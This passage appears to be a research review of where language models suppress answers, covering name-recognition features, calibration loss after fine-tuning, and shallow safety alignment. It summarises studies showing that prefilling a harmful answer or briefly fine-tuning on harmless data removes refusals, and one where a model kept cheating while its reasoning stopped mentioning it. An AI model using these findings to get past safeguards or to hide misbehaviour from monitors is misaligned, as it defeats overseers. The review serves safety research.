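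s = f_unknown − f_known

where each f is the share of names in that group on which the feature was active. They selected the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, so it had to work for songs and films as well as for players. The best features were in the middle layers. The one for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", while its counterpart for known names was active on "Michael Jordan".

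The known-name and unknown-name features both came from the base model, but they also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced declining slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour. Refusal on grounds of harm seems to have developed differently, since Du and colleagues found a largely new direction for it in the chat model.

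The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma, as in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, certain attention heads carry facts from the last token of a name to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention, even to famous names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

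This is evidence that the model suppresses an answer before it forms. The model still stores the facts about a famous player, and its early layers have probably gathered many of them at the player's name, but less of that information reaches the position where the reply begins. If the model formed an answer and then discarded it, this transfer would be intact. Goel and colleagues found a similar effect on attention when users stated a harmful purpose.

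The evidence is somewhat indirect. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention on sentences for the model to complete, not on the chat questions that it declined. In the chat experiments, they also added the feature to the tokens between the name and the reply, so it could have promoted a refusal directly rather than through the attention heads. The vectors they added were about twice as long as the hidden states, a very large disturbance. The effects on refusal were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

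### Declining by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognizing a name seems to switch off a default tendency to decline. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. Haiku apologizes and says that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it continues a sentence about him with "Pickleball".

A group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. The chat format alone activates them, because they receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default, strengthen the "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit both groups, and Haiku replies "Basketball". Anthropic called it counter-intuitive that the model declines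 by default.

The "can't answer" features push Haiku towards an apology, while the word "sport" in the question activates features that push it towards naming a sport. For Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger. This resembles an override at the output stage, but the sport features contain no fact about Batkin and only favor the kind of answer the question requires. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. If they had not known that Batkin was obscure, they might have mistaken this guess for an answer the model had been withholding.

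The same mechanism can also fail by letting the model give a wrong answer when it should decline. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

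A simple sum shows how such an error can arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default pushes the model towards declining with a strength of 3, and that recognizing a name subtracts an amount r:

push towards declining = 3 − r

If r is 0 for Batkin, 5 for Jordan and 3.5 for Karpathy, subtracting r from 3 gives 3, −2 and −0.5, so the model declines only for Batkin. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the weights store the title of a paper by Karpathy. Once the name has switched off the default of declining, the model produces the most plausible title it can.

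This account of Haiku is incomplete. The interventions had interesting effects only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan.

A follow-up experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B used the same two names. Strengthening the features specific to Jordan in a sentence about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, enough to make it the top prediction. But those features included the model's associations with Jordan, so they may have supplied "basketball" itself and not just marked the name as familiar. The experiment also found no small set of features that acted as a switch. Removing all 4,697 Jordan-specific features lowered the probability of "basketball" after Jordan's name from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had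 about the same effect. The base model did not decline by default, as one would expect if fine-tuning creates that default.

### Familiarity and truth

Errors about familiar names are also hard to prevent by training. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements. It got 3,506 right. They divided the errors by blocking attention to each statement's subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

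A probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished the other errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. For associated errors, the score was only 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Associated errors and correct answers are similar partly because of how the errors were sorted, but the two also had similar hidden states at the subject, where the sorting involved no intervention.

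They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to decline. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. Training on associated errors instead raised the 28% only to 33%. On questions that lead to associated errors, the model may have little internal sign of uncertainty that training could connect to "I don't know".

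The first kind of training also made the model decline 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, although its weights very probably still store those answers. Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model still computed them, so its refusals could come from blocked recall or from a late override.

### Whether confidence depends on a candidate answer

A network can recognize a name before it retrieves the fact needed to answer the question. It could also try to retrieve the fact first and decline if the result is weak, in which case it would compute a candidate answer even when it outputs "I don't know".

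Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, looked for evidence of this second route in eight models and five sets of questions, most of them about facts. They trained a probe on the last layer to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. For one set of experiments, they blanked out the subject's tokens in the question, restored one hidden state at a time, and recorded both the probability of the correct answer, m, and the probe's confidence, p. If the same parts of the network produce both, each restoration should recover the same share of each:

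(m_restored − m_blanked) / (m_normal − m_blanked) = (p_restored − p_blanked) / (p_normal − p_blanked)

The two shares largely agreed. Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence on factual questions comes mainly from the process of answering them. However, a network needs to identify the subject both to find the answer and to judge whether the subject is familiar, so restoring the subject would help with both even if the two calculations were otherwise separate. The shares also differed in some cases. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google".

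When the model declines, it also may not be using the information that the probe detects. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model usually forms a candidate answer before saying that it doesn't know.

### Correct answers that models do not give

The best-known evidence that models hold unstated answers comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They took about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each from chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. If the correct answer was not among them, they added it. They measured knowledge of a fact as

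K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The scores came either from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its hidden states.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, although Gemma had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

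Across the three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it.

This is strong evidence that the models store more than they output, but not that they compute the missing answer. The probe read hidden states from runs in which the candidate answer was in the text, so the network only had to recognize it, as in a multiple-choice question. Gemma may not have represented "Volvo Buses" at all while it was writing "BMW". The models also gave wrong answers rather than declining to answer.

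Researchers who looked for the missing answer without supplying it found little sign of it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to wrong answers that Mistral 7B gave with high confidence. The correct token ranked first in only about 4% of cases in both the base and the chat model, and linear probes on the hidden states didn't recover it either. Huang and colleagues say that the network suppresses the correct answer, but the token would also rank low if the network had never retrieved it. Because the figures for the two models are nearly identical, they give no reason to attribute the low rank to fine-tuning.

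Logic problems give the clearest signs of a withheld answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on statements they had to judge true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Random words such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect in its place, and one model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

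When the researchers removed the extra option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% of them right. Half would be right by chance. If a model can solve a share k of these problems and guesses on the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, which gives k = 0.32

So the models could probably solve about a third of the problems that they had marked "Unknown".

Ling and colleagues conclude that later layers override a correct answer that the middle layers preserve. They base this on a logit-lens comparison of different versions of OLMo 3 7B and on the other models' written reasoning. A classifier found that the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown" in this way, and a wrong one in another 37.4%. An override is plausible where the reasoning was right, but it can't account for all the cases. These problems also supply every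 premise in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about questions that require a model to recall a fact.

A model can also answer despite an internal signal of uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect internally that a question has no answer and still answer it.

### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the usual reference for the finding that training after pretraining damages calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2026 paper also points out that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give "I don't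 know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

Huang and colleagues measured the change in five pairs of base and chat models on 22,267 factual questions. They took the average probability per token of an answer as the model's confidence. Their summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

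error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

They report that chat models made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence. Part of that increase is because the chat models were highly confident much more often, including when they were right. The middle columns below correct for this by showing confident errors as a share of all confident answers.

| Model | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Same, chat | Calibration error, base | Same, chat |
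|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Even after this correction, high confidence is a much worse guide to accuracy in the chat models. Preference training can contribute to this directly. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral chat model further with DPO, its confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. If the data always mark the same reply in a pair as preferred, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, so the loss puts no limit on that gap.

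In the logit lens, the winning token's lead grew mainly in the last 15% of layers. The base model's rare confident answers followed the same course, so this late growth doesn't mean that fine-tuning added overconfidence in those layers. Du and colleagues had already found that changes to the entropy neurons in the last MLP don't explain the difference in confidence between base and chat models.

Much of the change seems to be in how a model expresses uncertainty. Huang and colleagues also tested three chat models in the plain format they used for base models. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, which they take as proof that the changed weights are mainly responsible. But by their own counts, dropping the chat format removed between 49% and 85% of the increase. The weights were the same with and without the chat format, so a large part of the overconfidence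 depends on the model being in the assistant role, much as Haiku's default of declining does.

Other results suggest that information about uncertainty survives fine-tuning. In a chat version of an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active before the reply began, that distinguished questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, with a score of 0.73. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), research from 2023 found that chat models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their output probabilities, though later work found that stated confidence also tends to be too high.

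Fine-tuning probably changes more than how a model expresses its confidence, however. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording, while the base model was already well calibrated on individual versions of a question. If rewording a question changes which answer a model favours, its underlying preferences among the answers have become less stable, and reporting its confidence more accurately would not restore that stability.

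## Where suppression falls within a long reply

A model's hidden states can contain a one-word answer before the model writes anything, but the model works out most of a page of instructions while writing it. In a long reply, the token at which suppression begins therefore matters as well as the layer.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B one token at a time. They took 330 harmful instructions and obtained a harmful answer to each from a different model. At each position k, they gave both versions the instruction x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and measured how much the two predictions for the next token differed:

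D_k = KL( π_chat(next token | x, y₁…y_(k−1)) ‖ π_base(next token | x, y₁…y_(k−1)) )

Qi and colleagues compared chat models' predictions with those of their base models at each token of harmful answers, using the KL divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, where the chat models predicted the continuation much as the base models did. When the researchers gave the chat models the start of a harmful answer to complete, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied portion grew longer.

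The chat models' refusals nearly all opened with the same few words. Llama 2 chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Forcing a reply to open with a refusal phrase made even models without safety training much less harmful. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2–16% when its reply had to start with such a phrase. For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1–14%. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could produce most of the safe behaviour in these tests by changing only the opening.

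The probability of a whole reply shows why this is enough. It is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.6 to 0.0006. The whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, stays the same. When the model instead begins with "I cannot", it never computes those later probabilities, because they depend on harmful tokens that its reply doesn't contain. Most of the harmful answer is therefore never computed, although the weights still store the ability to produce it. The block is upstream in token order, whichever layer produces the refusal.

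A low divergence at later tokens shows that two models make similar predictions, but safety training may still have changed the computation behind them. Divergence can also fall because text becomes more predictable as it goes on. If both models give the same token a probability of 0.95, they can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 0.05.

In a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the chat and base versions stays well above zero later in the reply. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical token from the chat model's distribution is about 6 times as likely in the chat model as in the base model at the start, and 1.6 times as likely later on. Over a hundred tokens, a divergence of 0.5 per token adds up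 to 50, compared with 9 for five opening tokens at 1.8. Qi and colleagues' description of the divergence from safety training as falling mostly on the opening tokens may therefore not hold for this model.

Much of the difference later in a reply seems to be stylistic. The tokens that were more likely under the base model than under the chat model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. However, Bach and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3 for this analysis, so some of the differences may come from pretraining.

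### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary training data do little to change a model's predictions later in a reply. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely generates a harmful beginning that could lower its score.

Two papers from 2026 analyse how the gradients vary along a reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its argument relies on the gradient nearly vanishing at any token to which the model already gives a probability close to one. A base model rarely starts its reply with "I cannot", so the gradient there is large. After "I cannot", the model already gives a high probability to something like "fulfill your request",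 so the gradient is small. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model already gives the later tokens such high probabilities and the training steps are sufficiently small, later predictions stay close to the base model's.

Their measurements support a weaker version of the condition. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities that two Llama base models assigned to successive tokens. For both kinds of reply, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5 rather than nearly one. At 0.5, the gradient is smaller than at the opening but has not disappeared, and a long reply contains many such tokens. The analysis explains why training acts more strongly on the opening, but not why it would act only there.

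For RLHF, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from a score for the harmfulness of the complete reply. Let h_t be the expected score once the model has written t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient is then

average of Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | x, y₁…y_(t−1)) )

The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more likely at this position are also the ones that lead to more harm. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, it is zero, and this position provides no training signal. The size of the signal is limited by how much each token changes the expected harm, which Young measures as

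I_t = average of (h_t − h_(t−1))²

Suppose a hypothetical model complies with half of all harmful requests. Expected harm is 0.5 before the reply, 0.9 after a compliant first token and 0.1 after a refusing one. Either token shifts expected harm by 0.4, so I₁ is 0.4² = 0.16. If every finished reply scores either 0 or 1, the values of I_t add up to 0.25, the total variance of the scores. The first token accounts for 64% of that variance, and later tokens account for the remaining 36%.

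Young concludes that standard objectives cannot train later positions to avoid harm, however good the optimization. This holds only if the opening completely determines whether the reply is harmful. A reply that starts badly can still turn into a refusal, and wherever that is possible, later tokens affect the harm and receive some training signal. Young's paper is purely theoretical, but it makes a testable prediction. Because all positions share the same weights, training should change later predictions somewhat, but it should not make the model more likely to turn back from a harmful answer. Bach and colleagues found differences in punctuation and formatting that fit this prediction, although they did not measure how often models turn back.

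Other results suggest that training can also affect later parts of a reply. Qi and colleagues increased the divergence later in the reply by training on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that introduces the training data in stages.

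The decision can also come later in the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a method that has the model write an assessment of the request before it answers. With this method, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token where the model states its decision, and then faded. Safety training seems to have the most effect where the training examples place the choice between answering and refusing, which for most chat models is in the first few words.

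A model that is continuing a harmful answer may still be able to recognize it as harmful. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the model's hidden states distinguish harmful text from harmless text more clearly as the text gets longer. But the signal was clear only at special tokens the researchers inserted, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and was much weaker at the words of the answer. The inserted tokens may cause the network to reassess the text, so the finding is weak evidence that the network was detecting the harm as it wrote.

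### What the network represents before the first word

The output-stage view would apply to long replies if a network prepared a draft before it began to write. The best evidence for anything like this comes from Dong and colleagues, whose classifiers predicted features of a reply from the hidden states of the prompt. They tested four chat models and their base versions. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time on the story task, which had four possible animals, and 20% of the time on the multiple-choice task, which had five possible answers. The classifiers also beat guessing on datasets they had not been trained on.

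These predictions contain far less information than a reply. Identifying one of four animals takes 2 bits, and one of five options takes about 2.3. Lyu and colleagues measured a probability of roughly 0.5 for each later token of a reply, or about one bit per token, so identifying a particular 300-token reply would take around 300 bits. The features Dong and colleagues found are closer to a topic and an approximate length than to a draft, though the hidden states may hold more than they looked for.

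Dong and colleagues repeated the test at several points in a story. Their classifiers were good at predicting which animal the model would name at the start of the story, worse in the middle, and better again just before the model named it. If the model had been copying from a finished plan, accuracy should not have dropped. They suggest that models begin with a general outline, then attend mostly to the next few words. They did not intervene on the hidden states, so the classifiers might have picked up features of the prompt that merely tend to precede certain replies.

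Experiments on rhyming poems provide causal evidence that a language model plans ahead, though over a short distance. In work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end with one of them, and changing these representations changed the line. The model had selected the last word in advance, but it still had to work out the words leading up to it.

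Both studies concern text that the models later wrote, so neither shows that a model about to refuse has planned the reply it withholds. Before a refusal, the same classifiers might well predict the length of the refusal and nothing about the withheld instructions.

### Decisions before written reasoning

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that refusals by four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, could be predicted from the first token of their reasoning. A linear probe on the hidden state at that token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with scores of 0.84–0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used only the first word did little better than chance. If the models used their written reasoning to decide whether to refuse, the decision should become predictable only as the reasoning develops.

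They also cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model complete the reply eight times from each. If q is the share of these replies that refused, their measure of how open the decision remained is

4q(1 − q)

The measure of disagreement among replies is 1 when refusing and answering are equally likely, and 0 when all the replies agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, its average was below 0.2 in every model (a 95% to 5% split would give 0.19). For 70–97% of prompts, the usual decision was the same whether the models reasoned first or had to reply immediately.

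The result is about the decision to refuse, not the content of the answer. The reasoning may still contain information that the model did not have before writing it. In the parity problem that Xu and colleagues used, a model could not give the right answer until it had worked through the whole sequence. A model can therefore decide early to refuse and still compute harmful details while reasoning.

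### Content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer

Some suppression is visible in a model's written reasoning, without any probe. If the reasoning contains an answer that the final reply leaves out, the network must have computed that answer in the same run. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the reasoning and the final reply separately for DeepSeek's R1 and six smaller models that learned from long written reasoning. It used two sets of harmful requests, and another model, Llama Guard, judged whether each part was safe.

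| Reasoning | Final answer | StrongREJECT requests | WildJailbreak requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On the first set, about 35% of the safe answers followed unsafe reasoning (22.4 out of 63.5). On the second set, which consists of jailbreaks, about 14% did. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that the 70-billion-parameter model in the R1 family gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning in 17% of cases.

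These rates are approximate. Llama Guard's labels matched human judgments of complete replies 88.2% of the time, so its errors could account for some of the mixed cases. Reasoning labeled "unsafe" also might not contain the withheld instructions, because it might discuss a dangerous subject at length without solving the user's problem.

In their audit of political censorship, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for particular content in both parts. They drew 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one through the company's online service. They also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China. For every topic, they counted how many of its keywords appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

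relevance = 100 × (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the reasoning)

R1 gave neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 topics (1.9%). The service returned an error message for four of these and an empty reply for eight. For another 72 topics, 11.1% of all 646, the reasoning contained at least one keyword and the answer contained none. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics. That alone is weak evidence of a difference, since at a rate of 11.1% the chance of finding no cases among 20 topics would still be

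(1 − 0.111)²⁰ ≈ 9%

But relevance scores were also lower overall for the sensitive topics, and statistical tests made chance an unlikely explanation.

This is the most direct evidence of suppression after a model has begun to address a topic. The model generates the reasoning as text, so it had represented the topic, selected it and written it out before omitting it from the answer. This is weaker evidence that the model withheld facts, because a keyword may appear in the reasoning only because R1 restated the question, and an answer may discuss the topic without using the keyword.

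To find out what content R1's answers left out, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "government" and "transparency", but also "objective", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 may have used words like the last four because it was reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing instead of answering the original question. The comparison can't distinguish such differences from R1's omissions.

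The audit also doesn't establish that training caused the suppression. The error messages suggest that the online service had a filter outside the model, which might have influenced other replies too. Even if training was responsible, R1's answers don't show which layer suppressed the topic. The topic was already in the preceding text when the model began its answer. The network could have blocked attention to it, as Haiku did with the right option in a multiple-choice question, or selected it and then overridden it in its final layers.

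### Training on answers can change the reasoning

A model may have considered the withheld content even if its reasoning doesn't mention it, because training may have changed the reasoning too. Developers can try to leave the reasoning unaffected by scoring only the final answer, but research by Marks and colleagues suggests that this is not enough. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), they found that penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its answers can also stop it from mentioning cheating in its reasoning, even while it continues to cheat.

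One cause is that the answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions a forbidden topic in half of its reasoning texts. Its answer mentions the topic 60% of the time after such reasoning and 10% of the time otherwise. Training gives a reward of −1 whenever the answer mentions it and ignores the reasoning. With β = 0.5, the formula for the optimum under RLHF multiplies the probability of each penalized reply by e^(−2), or 0.135. Before rescaling, the two kinds of reasoning then have weights of

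with the topic: 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.135) ≈ 0.241

without the topic: 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135) ≈ 0.457

The share of reasoning texts that mention the topic falls from 50% to about 34.5%, although the reward does not score the reasoning. Texts that didn't mention the topic more often led to answers that avoided the penalty, so training made such texts more likely.

The other cause is that a model uses the same weights for its reasoning and its answer, so training that makes certain words less likely in one can also make them less likely in the other. Similarly, Young expects changes at the opening of a reply to affect later positions.

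Both effects can occur while the network still represents the topic. Training might have removed the topic from the hidden states as well as the written text, or only from the text. An answer that appears in R1's reasoning must therefore have been available to the network, but its absence from the reasoning is weaker evidence, because it is compatible with the upstream view, the output-stage view and the possibility between them.

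## What further training and filtered training data reveal

Further training can show whether a model has stored an answer it withholds. Suppose a chat model refuses to explain a laboratory technique, and someone then trains it on a few dozen cooking recipes. If the model now explains the technique correctly, the explanation can't have come from the recipes, so the weights must already have stored it.

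When researchers retrain a model on related material, they test it on facts that the material left out. They also keep the training short. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) explains that with little data and few steps, the result reflects how easily a behaviour returns, not how much computing was used to retrieve it. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because stronger training might have recovered more.

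Even when further training clearly recovers an answer that a model had refused to give, this shows only that the model stored the answer, not that the original network computed it while refusing. The same is true when rewording the request recovers the answer.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. They also reported that a little further training on a relevant task can revive those abilities. Later researchers have tested how far this applies to refusals.

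### Refusals lost through harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two chat models on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and replies. They did the same with versions that had received extra safety training through supervised fine-tuning on 256 or 10,000 examples. A language model judged the models' replies to a separate set of harmful requests.

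| Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B chat | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
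| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

A Llama model with extra DPO training went from 0% to 67%. Guo and colleagues did not test models they had trained with RLHF.

The paper describes the loss of general ability as mild, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama. The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, the advantage over guessing fell from 41.5 to 27.5 percentage points, a loss of about a third. The equivalent Qwen model lost only 6% of its advantage and still stopped refusing most harmful requests, so a model can lose its refusals while keeping most of its general ability.

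To find out what had happened to the refusal, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens at the position where the reply begins. At each layer they calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In a safety-trained Llama model, refusal words began to outscore compliance words in the late layers. After further training on harmless data, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and went higher, so refusal words never outscored them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives but compliance overtakes it.

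Here the network overrides the refusal near the output, whereas in the output-stage view it overrides an answer. The late change of sign in the original model does not clearly support that view, because it concerns only the opening words and the lens can make a refusal look later than it is. The rising refusal scores are also weak evidence by themselves. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a word's score can rise without the word becoming more likely, and the readings covered only harmful requests.

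Guo and colleagues then copied hidden states from the safety-trained model into the retrained one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the difference in the margin, but a strong effect at that layer was almost certain, as it was for the last-layer patches by Nguyen and colleagues. The patches at earlier layers are more informative. Their effect was weaker and grew with depth, which suggests that the retrained model's later layers no longer turned a restored state into a refusal. However, each patch covered only one position, and later attention heads could still draw on the unrestored positions before it.

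The third piece of evidence concerns the weights. For each block of weights, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. Guo and colleagues measured the block's "sharpness" as

sharpness = the largest average of (g·v)² over all directions v of length one

Sharpness indicates how strongly a small change to the weights, in the most sensitive direction, could affect a response. After further training on harmless data, sharpness in the matrix that produces the last MLP's output rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues infer that the harmless training disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that normally leads to a refusal.

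The rise could instead be a consequence of the lost refusals. As in Lyu and colleagues' analysis of opening tokens, the gradient grows as the probability P of the target falls. With only two candidate words, its size is proportional to 1 − P. If the probability of a refusal fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the squared gradient would grow by a factor of

(0.4 / 0.1)² = 16

The model still answered most of the science questions correctly, so a small increase there is unsurprising. This doesn't explain why sharpness for refusals fell further in the middle layers after the harmless training. The last layers may therefore have a special role, but the measurements don't establish that the change in those layers caused the loss.

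Refusals also came back quickly. After the model was trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples reduced harmful replies to zero, and after training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representations of harm had survived. Those representations probably had survived, but they could have come from pretraining rather than from safety training. The 13 refusals in *LIMA* suggest that ten examples might teach a model to refuse again even if nothing remained of its earlier safety training.

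Guo and colleagues also started the retrained models' replies with a refusal phrase, which cut harmful replies from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model. The same objection applies here, because Qi and colleagues had seen a similar effect in base models without any safety training.

### A safety mechanism masked by reasoning

Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied two models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, that had been trained on long reasoning texts in the style of DeepSeek-R1. On one set of harmful requests, the models gave harmful replies 33% and 45% of the time. The most effective of three kinds of safety text added to the prompt lowered these rates to 17% and 23%, but it also lowered each model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 11 percentage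 points.

Li and colleagues suspected that the reasoning mechanism was masking a safety mechanism that still existed. They removed neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safe replies, and harmful replies became much less common. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. They concluded that the extra training had left the safety mechanism in place but over-activated the reasoning mechanism.

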